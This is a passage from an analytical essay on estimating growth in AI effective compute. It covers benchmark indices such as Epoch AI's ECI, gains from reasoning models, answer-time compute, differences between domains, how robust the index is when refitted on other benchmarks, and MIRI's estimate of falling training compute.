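| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5× | 6× | about 1.2 |

The same extra training was worth 1,700× on MATH but only 5× on GSM8K, though both are mathematics benchmarks, so an index has no single growth rate for mathematics to weight. Davidson and colleagues find some of these figures implausibly high and suspect the straight line used to estimate them, but comparing models directly, without a line, also supports a large difference between benchmarks. On the two hardest benchmarks, MATH and OCWCourses, the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers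 in a model), beat the original PaLM with 540 billion, so the gain was above 67×. On GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, a 62-billion-parameter Minerva did slightly worse than the largest PaLM, so the gain was below 9×.

Davidson and colleagues note that a high gain can mean that the enhancement is very useful, or that extra training compute does little on that benchmark. Benchmark choice can also inflate the figures, because researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does best. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little data for its size. A well-balanced model trained with the same compute would have scored higher, so the estimated gains would have been smaller. For these reasons, the ranking of domains by compute-equivalent gain is less informative than it looks. The ranking also doesn't measure growth per year, because each figure describes a single improvement.

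### Reasoning models

The largest recent jump came from reasoning models. Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, tried to express it in training compute. They fitted a logistic curve from pre-training compute to the score on each benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT series as the reference family. They then paired reasoning models with the ordinary models they were probably built on, mainly o1 with GPT-4o. For each pair, they used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute would have produced the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the ordinary model's compute. Reasoning training probably adds less than 20% to the ordinary model's compute, so nearly all of the resulting factor comes from the method.

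On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9×. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, and on OTIS Mock AIME, another competition mathematics test. They also repeated it for OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 is the most speculative, because o3 may have been developed from GPT-4.1.

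Of the other model families, only Anthropic's Claude allowed a similar estimate. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a curve, Llama had no clear reasoning version, and Gemini had no compute estimates. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which is a guess, its gains fall in the same range as OpenAI's, between 1× and 100× with a central estimate around 10×.

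For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain on Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. This is weak evidence that mathematics gains more than science, because it comes from one model and the ranges are as wide as 1–100×. Results also varied within mathematics, where the GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH and Claude did the reverse.

Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on all the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection that had suitable pairs of models. About a tenth showed essentially no improvement, while most of the rest improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models scored hardly any better on GeoBench, where a model has to guess where a photograph was taken, or on Lech Mazur's Writing, a test of creative fiction. The compute-equivalent gain on these two benchmarks should be close to 1×,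 but Ho and Berg did not fit compute curves for them. Their evidence for a domain gap therefore combines compute-equivalent gains for science and mathematics with plain scores for everything else.

Their explanation is that training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and that AI companies have put a lot of effort into mathematics. They are not very confident, because some results don't fit. For example, reasoning models also led on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers. They beat GPT-4.5 there, although it probably used more training compute and has a reputation for good writing. The collection also favours closed questions with checkable answers, so it probably overstates how widely the gains spread.

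If we take the figures at face value, a 10× gain in mathematics and none in recall would raise effective compute about 3× on an index that weights the two equally and has the same k for both. A mathematics-only index would show the full 10×. This is a one-time difference, and growth rates would keep differing only if reasoning training kept improving mathematics faster than everything else. Ho and Berg expected high returns to continue for at least a year, with mathematics and programming ahead.

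### Compute spent at answer time

Reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer, which effective compute leaves out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 2–3 times as much text per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking raised its output by another 10–20 times. The reference curve for the GPT series comes from models that answer without long reasoning, so matching a reasoning model's score to that curve attributes the whole improvement to training.

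Ho and Berg could roughly separate the two sources because Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs with or without extended thinking. On a log scale, about half the gain came from reasoning training and half from the extra thinking time, so if the total is 10×, each accounts for a factor of about 3. The half they assign to training includes some effect of longer answers, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes longer answers even with extended thinking off. They also ignored pre-training improvements within the reference family, which they think may make their total too low.

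This confound can distort comparisons between domains because extra answer time helps some domains more than others. Majority voting in the Minerva results adds only answer-time compute, since the same model just produces more attempts. It multiplied the compute-equivalent gain by about 700 on MATH and about 2.4 on MMLU-STEM. The comparison isn't quite even, as voting used at least 64 attempts on the mathematics benchmarks and at least 16 on the science ones, but GSM8K also got the larger number and its factor was only 1.2. Voting helps most on problems that the model often gets wrong but where the right answer still turns up more often than any single wrong one.

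Code benefits for a different reason. A program can run candidate solutions against tests and discard the failures, whereas a recalled fact, such as a date of birth, can't be tested this way. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated a thousand or more solutions per problem and filtered them with tests. With a million solutions instead of a thousand, its smallest version, with 300 million parameters, did better than a version trained with 100 times as much compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that a thousandfold increase in attempts is worth more than a 100-fold increase in training compute.

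*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* complicates this contrast, because thinking helps with facts too. The paper covers 13 models and 4 million responses. In Google Research's account of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't retrieve. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts, and many of their errors were retrieval failures, especially for obscure facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction. Thinking before answering improved retrieval. So the answer-time credit isn't limited to mathematics and code, though thinking can only recover facts that the model has already stored.

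Thinking time belongs in an estimate of what current systems can do, but it is a confound in an estimate of how quickly training is becoming more efficient. The second estimate should exclude it, or at least give the reference models the same answer budget. Otherwise, on a benchmark mix heavy in mathematics and code, using more compute to produce answers looks like progress in training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, goes further and lists long reasoning, learning from human feedback and the ability to handle images among the changes that one can't really quantify as efficiency at all.

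*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks what it costs to run a benchmark at a given level of performance. For frontier models, that price fell by about 5–10× a year on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering benchmarks. These domains differ far less than those in the Minerva table. But prices fall because of cheaper chips and competition as well as better models, and these prices don't include training compute. A domain where the price of a fixed score falls quickly may therefore have fast or slow growth in effective compute.

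### Factual recall

The case for slow effective-compute growth is strongest for factual recall, and the evidence mostly concerns model size. Several studies agree that bigger models know more facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall rises linearly with the logarithm of size across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The slope is the same across model families, but Llama models are above the common trend and Gemma and Qwen models are below it. This is the pattern that the equation C = k ln F + b assumes, with size in place of compute.

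The slope also differs between skills. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), scores for recalling facts stored in the model rose by 0.059 for each unit of log model size, and scores for linguistic competence rose by 0.029. If both scores improved by the same amount per year, and if their compute slopes differed in the same proportion, the yearly growth factor estimated from linguistic competence would be roughly the square of the one estimated from recall, for example about 25× instead of 5×.

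*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens (pieces of text). Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so with the tokens fixed it is proportional to model size, and the slope measured against size is also a slope against compute. On WWTBM, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy rose by about 19.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. That makes k about 8.5 points per unit of ln F, or about 6 points for each doubling of compute. The slope could be different for a well-balanced family, because a developer with more compute would normally increase the data as well as the model. The largest of these models had only 22 training tokens per parameter, compared with 791 for the smallest.

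*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI, tests most directly whether models of a given size have improved at factual recall over time. Li used factual questions at seven levels of difficulty to compare 100 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released between September 2023 and June 2026. After he accounted for size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning benchmarks, the capability that fits into a given number of parameters doubles about every 3.5 months. If recall had followed that trend, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month.

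As a rough conversion, a doubling every 3.5 months multiplies effective model size by about 11 a year. The observed trend is a tenth as fast, or about 1.3× a year, and the data are compatible with no gain. Li also used the link between score and size to estimate the size of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions those estimates. The critics accept that score and size are correlated but think Li overstates how closely.

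Other results point the same way with less precision:

- *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that models of a given size can reach. For models with 13 billion parameters in the latest period, it is about 94% on MATH level 5 but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that demands more knowledge.
- In *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (2025), most newer versions of the same models from 2024 did no better than older ones, and the latest GPT-4o did slightly worse. Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 were exceptions. This comparison is only over time and covers a single year.

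This does not yet show that effective *compute* for recall has stood still. Suppose a new 13-billion-parameter model was trained on four times as many tokens as an old one of the same size but knows no more. It took about four times the compute to reach the same recall, so the efficiency gain in compute is below 1×. The opposite can happen with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Predictable Confabulations* found that their recall follows their total number of parameters, whereas their training compute depends mostly on the parameters they use. Such a model can store more facts for the same training compute even though each parameter stores no more than before, and a comparison at equal size would miss that gain.

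The one compute-based estimate for an exam that leans on knowledge comes from the Epoch AI newsletter post, which compares gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with GPT-3 on MMLU. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher. Converting that gap to compute using the trend among OpenAI's non-reasoning models gives an efficiency gain of about 2–5× a year. That is well above the 1.3× from Li's data, but it comes from one pair of models, and MMLU rewards reasoning and test-taking as well as memory. The estimate also has the answer-time problem, since gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model.

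Effective compute probably grows more slowly for factual recall than for mathematics, but a weighted index should not set recall's growth rate to zero. The size-based studies are strong evidence that better training recipes have done less for stored facts than for reasoning. Estimating effective-compute growth for recall would require results from the same factual test on reference model families from several years, with known training compute.

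### Perception

For perception, the ImageNet results measure compute equivalence and show gains of roughly 1.7× to 2.5× a year, but they describe specialised image classifiers from 2012 to about 2022. Today's general models process images alongside text, and their developers train them quite differently, so the old rate may not apply to them.

For newer models, Ho and Berg compare scores but give no compute curve. GeoBench scores barely improved with reasoning, and Ho and Berg suggest that image interpretation may be part of the bottleneck. But reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also requires interpreting images. The measured benefit of reasoning training therefore depends on the visual test, and an index containing only GeoBench would give a different estimate of progress in perception from one containing only VPCT. Visual scores also reflect skills other than perception.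 Using a road sign to work out which country a photograph shows, for example, takes factual knowledge as well as perception. Even if visual scores rose slowly, effective compute could still be growing fast, because its growth also depends on how much scaling compute raises those scores.

### Coding, agents and doubling times

The few compute-equivalent estimates for coding are all for single techniques, and most are old. Davidson and colleagues found a gain of about 6× from a set of improvements to AlphaCode's training and its selection of solutions, based on two versions of the model. A 300-million-parameter version with all the improvements solved 7.5% of problems, while a 1-billion-parameter version with none of them solved 6.7%. Having a model write and check its own programming puzzles, then train on the results, gave a gain of more than 22× over no coding-specific training. These gains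 are comparable to the 5× and 67× on school and university mathematics problems and far below the 1,700× on MATH, so they don't support the idea that coding improves faster than mathematics. They also don't provide a yearly rate.

Compute equivalence only partly applies to agents, because an agent program lets a language model run code, keep notes and browse the web, which no plain model can do at any size. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for most agent programs, and the estimates they did give were uneven. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the agent program LATS with GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with simple prompting, which puts its gain above 10×. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute per answer, so that gain partly reflects a large increase in compute at answer time. On HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents, they estimated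 a gain of about 400×, but the scaling curve rested on two data points.

Much of the evidence for rapid progress in agents consists of measured rates of improvement. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI, the horizon's growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024, some months after growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models. METR's tasks come mainly from software work, so the acceleration doesn't show that agents improved equally in other fields.

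A doubling time gives the yearly gain s but not the compute slope k, so it can't determine the growth rate of effective compute by itself. Suppose the time horizon in some domain doubles every four months, or grows 8× a year. If the horizon is proportional to effective compute, effective compute also grows 8× a year. If quadrupling effective compute only doubles the horizon, effective compute must grow 64× a year. If doubling effective compute quadruples the horizon, effective compute only needs to grow about 2.8× a year.

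As with index points, a domain whose horizon grows more slowly can still have faster growth in effective compute. This also applies to doubling times for cybersecurity tasks, or for any other field where only the growth in task length is measured.

Acceleration is slightly more informative because k cancels out if it stays constant. A 40% faster trend would then mean 40% faster growth in ln F, so growth of 8× a year would become about 18×. But reasoning training could alter k, because it helps larger models more on some tasks and adds answer-time compute on all of them. To measure k for agentic work, researchers would need to run the same agent program, with the same answer budget, on models of several sizes trained with one recipe. Davidson and colleagues suggest a related test that compares two agent programs, because comparing one with a bare model makes little sense when the bare model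 can't attempt the task.

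## Refitting an index on other sets of benchmarks

Few studies measure effective compute within a single domain, but an analyst can also test how much the benchmark mix matters by removing, adding or reweighting benchmarks, refitting the whole index, and seeing how far the implied growth rate moves. Ho and colleagues report that their fit usually takes several seconds at most, and they have published the code. The hard part is deciding which benchmarks to change, because each way of choosing reveals some problems and misses others.

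### Four ways to change the benchmarks

The simplest design drops a random share of the benchmarks, refits the index and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which benchmarks happened to be available. It shows little about the effect of domains, because a random subset has nearly the same mix of domains as the full set. Of the 38 benchmarks in Ho and colleagues' fit, four are purely mathematical: GSM8K, MATH level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Dropping a random ten of the 38 removes all four about once in 350 tries, and dropping a random half removes them about once in 19. Thirteen others are older question-answering and language tests, and random dropping would almost never remove all of them.

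Leaving out one benchmark at a time takes 38 refits. This is a good way to find a single benchmark that drives the result, perhaps because of a faulty answer key or a wrongly copied score. The changes will look small, but they have to be scaled up to give a standard error. The usual formula, called the jackknife, multiplies their scatter by roughly the square root of the number of benchmarks. If removing a benchmark typically moves the yearly gain by 0.005 units, or about 1%, the standard error is about 0.03 units.

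Leave-one-out tests also miss the combined effect of similar benchmarks. If an analyst removes FrontierMath, the other mathematics benchmarks remain, and they tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in exactly the same order.) Removing one benchmark from a group of similar ones therefore changes the index little, even if the group as a whole affects it a lot.

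A rank correlation doesn't measure how fast effective compute grows, so the 0.68 doesn't show that the choice of domain also hardly matters. If every new model beat every older one at both mathematics and recall, the rank correlation would be 1, even if effective compute grew 207× a year in mathematics and 4.5× in recall, as in the invented example above.

Leaving out a whole domain avoids the problem of similar benchmarks, but the result is easy to misread. The weighted-mean formula for g shows why. If a domain has a share φ in g, removing it lowers g by

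φ(g_d − g) / (1 − φ)

Suppose mathematics has a 10% share, roughly what four of 38 equally weighted benchmarks would have, and its own rate is 207× a year while the index's is 26×. Removing mathematics lowers the index only to about 21×. A reader could easily conclude that the domains grow at similar rates, although the rate for mathematics is about ten times that of the rest. To recover the 207× from the drop, the analyst has to multiply the change in g by nine, which also multiplies any noise in it by nine.

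Removing a domain's benchmarks can also remove models, because Ho and colleagues require a minimum number of results per model. A model tested mostly on mathematics, for example, can drop out when the mathematics benchmarks are removed. The refit then differs from the original in both its benchmarks and its models.

Reweighting keeps every benchmark and every model. The analyst multiplies the fitting errors in one domain by some weight, refits, and repeats this for a range of weights. Users of the index need to know how steeply the implied growth rate changes with the weight. As with leaving out a domain, somebody has to decide which domain each benchmark belongs to. This is easy for GSM8K but not for GPQA Diamond, which tests both knowledge of science and reasoning about it.

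### What random dropping found

Ho and colleagues ran the first of these designs. They drew 100 random selections of benchmarks, refitted the scale on each, and measured how fast the frontier rose. The median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 on the full set, and the 95% interval was 0.43 to 0.64. They do not say what share of the benchmarks each selection left out, and leaving out more would widen the interval.

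The interval extends only about 20% either side of the median, but it implies a wide range of growth in effective compute. If k stays at 0.168, the lower end of 0.43 units a year implies growth of about 13× a year, and the upper end of 0.64 implies about 45×. Dividing out physical compute growth of about 4.5× a year leaves an efficiency gain of between 3× and 10× a year.

This uncertainty adds to the uncertainty in the trend itself. Frontier models scatter around the trend line, so its slope had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year on the full set of benchmarks. If the two sources of error were independent, the combined interval would be about 0.40 to 0.70 units a year, or roughly 11× to 65×.

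Some of the spread may only reflect changes of scale. In Ho and colleagues' method, each refit sets its scale using a single benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests common sense in reading pronouns. Its difficulty is fixed at 0 and its slope at 1. If removing other benchmarks only stretches the whole scale relative to WinoGrande, the implied growth rate stays the same. Ho and colleagues also computed the range of model capabilities in each refit, which would help to tell a stretched scale from a faster trend, but they report results only for the trend.

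The larger problem is that the 13× to 45× range uses the same k for every refit. A refit changes the estimated capabilities of the LLaMA models as well as those of frontier models, so k should change too. The next table shows how the range varies under four assumptions about k, taking the interval of 0.43 to 0.64 as given.

| How k behaves across the refits | Range of implied growth per year |
|---|---|
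| Rises and falls by the same factor as the yearly gain | about 25× in every refit |
| Stays at 0.168 | 13× to 45× |
| Varies as much as the yearly gain, but independently of it | about 10× to 60× |
| Falls by the same factor as the yearly gain rises | about 8× to 91× |

The top row applies if the refits differ mainly in how they stretch the scale, and the bottom row applies if they shift weight towards a domain like the invented mathematics example, which had a high yearly gain and a low compute slope. Nobody has published the k values that would show which row is closest to the truth. Even the bottom row's range may be too narrow, because randomly dropping benchmarks keeps the mix of domains roughly constant, and deliberately changing the mix could move both quantities further.

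### Tests that leave the benchmark mix alone

Ho and colleagues' other robustness checks are less relevant to the choice of benchmarks than they seem. In one, they replaced WinoGrande with other benchmarks as the anchor, and the estimated capabilities barely changed. We should expect this, because the same benchmarks stay in the fit whichever one is the anchor. The result is reassuring about the arithmetic but provides almost no evidence about how the mix of benchmarks affects the estimates.

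Another check varied the minimum number of benchmarks a model needed results on to be included. The fits looked very similar, though a lower minimum produced more outliers, that is, models whose capability came out much higher or lower than expected. This check changes which models are in the data rather than which benchmarks.

Changing the period had a larger effect than either. The main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 earlier benchmark results, the frontier trend fell to 0.42 units a year (95% interval 0.37 to 0.46), just below the lower end of the random-drop interval. With k at 0.168, that implies effective-compute growth of about 12× a year instead of 26×. They consider the earlier data much less reliable, and the longer period also gives more weight to the years before the speed-up of 2024. Still, the choice of start date has nothing to do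 with domains and halves the estimate, so any comparison of benchmark mixes has to cover the same years.

### Benchmarks that laboratories report

Ho and colleagues did compare two deliberately chosen sets of benchmarks, but they were looking for gaming, since AI companies might train towards certain benchmarks or publish only their best results. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.

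Separate fits have different scales, so comparing them requires a benchmark that appears in both. Ho and colleagues included one benchmark in both groups as an anchor, fitted each group, and repeated this with different anchors. On average, the fits placed models 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

They describe this as a sixth of a year's progress. At the overall trend of 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is about 0.22 years (2.6 months), closer to a fifth. At the faster pace of 0.689 units a year since April 2024, it is 0.17 years, or a sixth. They may have used the faster rate because all the benchmarks in this test date from 2024 or later.

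To test whether the gap of 0.12 could be due to chance, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random into two equal groups, 100 times for each anchor, and recorded the gap each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the anchor. They conclude that they have no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting. With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

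At k = 0.168, a gap of 0.12 units is equivalent to a factor of two in effective compute. About a fifth of the random splits of the recent benchmarks produced a gap at least that large. So two people who each took half of these benchmarks, with no preference for any domain, could easily disagree by a factor of two about a model's effective compute.

However, the two groups of benchmarks can disagree about levels and still give the same growth rate, as they would if models always came out twice as high on the reported benchmarks. The rates would differ only if the gap changed over time. If it grew from nothing to a factor of two over two years, the annual growth factor would be about 1.4 times as large on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues did not test whether the gap changed.

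The two groups also differ in subject matter. The reported benchmarks include two mathematics tests, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and two tests of software work, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The unreported benchmarks include no mathematics tests, but they do include GeoBench, the factory-building game Factorio, and tests of creative writing and computer-aided design. If the real gap had been large, it would have been impossible to tell whether publicity or subject matter caused it. Since the gap was not large, the comparison also serves as a rough test of domains, and it suggests that estimates of general capability are much the same with or without recent mathematics benchmarks, at least on average across models.

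### Why the domain-specific indices cannot settle it

Epoch AI's indices for mathematics (Math-ECI) and software engineering (SWE-ECI) are only partial refits. Epoch AI explains that it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general index. It re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using scores from that index's domain.

Reusing the slopes from the general fit removes differences in speed between domains, because that fit has already turned them into differences in slope. For example, if frontier models go from 20% to 80% on a mathematics benchmark in one year, while the general index rises by 14 points, the general fit gives the benchmark a slope of about 0.20. If the same rise on a software benchmark takes two years, while the general index rises by 28 points, the slope is about 0.10. When Epoch AI then uses these slopes to turn the scores back into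 capabilities, the frontier rises by 14 points a year in both domains, even though models improved twice as fast on the mathematics benchmark.

The final rescaling has a similar effect. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every variant of the index. These models came out about 14 months apart, so every domain gains exactly 20 points over that period, regardless of how much models improved in that domain. Epoch AI warns against using these indices to compare long-run progress between domains.

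The fixed points also make the general index look steadier than it may be. Epoch AI says that scores may shift slightly when it adds new models and benchmark results, so each update is a small refit. Its estimate of the recent frontier trend has gone from about 15 points a year to 14 while the benchmarks and the fitting method changed. This small change is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is fixed. GPT-5 falls within the period behind each figure, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only a few months before the later period begins, so the fixed distance limits how far either figure can move.

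The domain indices can show how models compare at a given time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the Math-ECI and 164 on the SWE-ECI, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Claude models have generally done better on software, and worse on mathematics, than their overall scores would predict. The indices can also show a sudden jump in one domain.

In principle, someone could still get a growth rate from the Math-ECI by measuring k on the same scale. If mathematics had always moved at the same multiple of the general pace, the general fit would have compressed the yearly gain and k equally, and their ratio would be correct. But small LLaMA models get their mathematics scores from easy tests and frontier models from hard ones, and the distance between the two comes from the general fit, so it reflects progress in every domain. If mathematics sped up more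 than other domains when reasoning models arrived, the general fit would compress the frontier's gain more than it compressed k, and the estimated growth rate for mathematics would be too low.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so for its Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first refits the whole index with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. The remaining steps are the same as for the other domains, so the Cyber ECI has the same limits. But the joint refit could show how a large change in the benchmark mix affects the general index. Epoch AI shows the Cyber ECI next to the published general scores rather than the general scores from the joint refit, so readers can't see how far the 34 benchmarks moved the index. It does publish the processed cyber results, so an outsider could check.

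### What a proper test involves

A test of the benchmark mix has to refit k each time it refits the index. Step by step, it would go like this:

1. Choose the subset of benchmarks, and the years to cover, before looking at any results. The subset needs tests hard enough for frontier models and tests easy enough for the reference families, with enough models tested on both to link them.
2. Refit capabilities, difficulties and slopes together on that subset. Keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index would bring back the general mix.
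3. Refit k on the same subset, using the reference families' new capabilities.
4. Convert the yearly gain of frontier models into a growth rate with the new k.
5. Compare the spread across subsets with sampling error. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on many random subsets with the same number of benchmarks, and check whether a domain's rate lies outside the range they produce.

Without the last step, the test would probably find large differences between domains even if there were none. Most of the noise comes from k. The compute slopes of the three LLaMA families differ enough that their average has a standard error of about 14%. Moving k by one standard error in either direction changes the implied growth rate from 26× to about 18× or 46×. Including distilled models adds a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. This barely changes the average, which becomes 0.1625, but four families are still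 very few.

Refitting on a subset estimates k from fewer benchmarks, so k will be even noisier. Suppose a mathematics-only refit gives a yearly gain of 0.60 and a k of 0.16, and a coding-only refit gives 0.50 and 0.18. The implied growth rates are about 43× and 16× a year. Despite this gap, a 20% error in each k gives overlapping ranges of 23× to 108× for mathematics and 10× to 32× for coding.

Some of this error is common to all subsets. If LLaMA 3.1 has a low k in every domain because of something in its recipe, every domain's rate rises but their ranking stays the same. The comparison should therefore use the same reference families throughout and look at the difference in g between two subsets, rather than at two separate intervals.

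There is also too little data for step 3. Of the 59 benchmarks Epoch AI now lists, at least seven are mathematical, but four of those are versions or tiers of FrontierMath, on which a small LLaMA model would score about zero. At most three of the seven (GSM8K, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) could help measure k for mathematics. Reweighting is more practical for now, because it keeps the older tests in the fit, so the LLaMA models can still be placed on the scale. It can show how fast the estimate changes as mathematics gets more weight, though it can't give a growth rate for mathematics alone.

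### Published reruns

No published analysis appears to have carried out all five steps. Several researchers have refitted the index or reused its code for other purposes.

The closest example of refitting Epoch AI's index on other benchmarks is the one-dimensional index in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab built as a first stage before separating four skills. It uses more benchmarks than Epoch AI does but leaves out eight that people find easy and models find hard, such as ARC-AGI and the visual physics test VPCT, which in effect drops most of a domain. It also includes human test-takers and counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker, so the choice of benchmarks may not be the only reason its scores differ from Epoch AI's. It also fixes the scale at 130 and 150, and it doesn't estimate a compute slope or convert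 scores to effective compute.

*A benchmark is a sensor* uses Epoch AI's public code to calculate how precisely each benchmark measures capability at each level. This would help with step 1 by showing which benchmarks can measure a small reference model's capability and which can measure a frontier model's, but the paper doesn't study growth rates.

Anthropic fits its own version of the index to the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that few results link the internal and public benchmarks, so the two indices are not directly comparable. Nobody outside the company can rerun the fit on another subset of the internal benchmarks.

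*Frontier Lag* (2026) shows that changing the index can change the size of a result without changing its direction. It measures how far the models tested in 12,668 academic papers lagged behind the best models available at the time. The typical paper lagged by about 10 ECI points. The lag was positive on three different capability scales and under every assumption about publication delay, but its size varied. On the ECI scale, it ranged from about 4 to 15 points depending on the assumed delay. This variation doesn't affect the finding that academic papers lag behind the frontier, but it would matter for an estimate of effective-compute growth, which exponentiates the size.

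A reply in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a way for readers to see how the index would look under hypothetical "rebasings". A tool that let anyone choose the benchmarks and refit the index would cover the first two steps. Users could get a growth rate from it only if it also showed the LLaMA models' scores on each new scale, so that they could measure k.

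## Comparing published indices

Published indices already use different benchmark mixes, so comparing them is an easy substitute for the refits that nobody has run. The comparison is imperfect because organisations that pick their own benchmarks usually pick their own models, dates and methods too.

### The cheapest model to reach a score

In December 2025 the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, an AI-risk research institute, estimated how fast the training compute needed for a given score is falling. It took scores from version 3.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which weighted ten benchmarks equally, and compute figures from Epoch AI's database. Its estimate was 16× a year with one method of combining the results and about 60× with another. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6×.

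For every fifth score from 5 to 65, the author went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached at least that score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The author then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those models' compute against release date to get a yearly rate.

| Score to be matched | Models on the line | Yearly fall in training compute | Weight |
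|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 5.7× | 0 |

(Only one model had reached 65, so that score has no rate.)

The 16× figure is the median of the twelve rates. The 60× figure is a weighted geometric mean of the same rates, 57× before rounding, and the author chose the weights by judgment. The lowest scores get less weight because the data contain few weak early models, and the highest scores get none.

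This is a second weighting choice, in addition to the benchmark weights, and it has a large effect. With equal weights on all twelve scores, the average is about 30×. With the author's weights, it is about 25× without the row for 45, and about 17× without the rows for 45 and 25. The ten benchmarks and their weights are the same in every case.

Giving more weight to higher index scores also gives more weight to the benchmarks that test mathematics, code and tool use. Random guessing would earn about 25% on GPQA, which has four options per question, and 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Each test counts for a tenth of the index, so guessing on both adds 3.5 points, and a model that scores 5 has done little more than guess on these two tests. A model that scores 45 must also do well on mathematics, code or tasks with tools.

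The choice of scores also brings back some of the dependence on scale that matching normally removes. Because the scores are evenly spaced, stretching the scale between 40 and 50 would put more of them near the 30,000× row.

### Objections to the estimate

One commenter under the post argued that two outliers, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe these models' developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. If so, any later model of similar ability would look like a huge efficiency gain. The author reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim and said they preferred the median, but noted that the fall in the average was still large, given that it probably came from Grok 3 alone.

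The commenter also thought the spread of the rates was itself a reason for caution. With only the models whose compute figures are most reliable, the rates run from 1.2× to 19,000×. With the least reliable ones included, the rate at a score of 50 is about 10¹⁶× a year, because Grok 4 was the first model to reach that score and models that used far less compute followed within two months. The author replied that nobody should trust the particular numbers, and that the post's overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Most of the rates were still above the 3× the author had believed before the analysis, and the commenter agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress.

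Other objections concerned the scores, since developers of later models are more likely to have trained towards the benchmarks and more questions leak over time. The author accepted both as limitations. Artificial Analysis marks some scores of older models as estimates without explaining where they come from, and another commenter thought this deserved more attention. Starting the data in July 2024, when most scores came from actual tests, gives a median of about 17× and a weighted average of about 71×, so the estimated scores probably matter less than the outliers.

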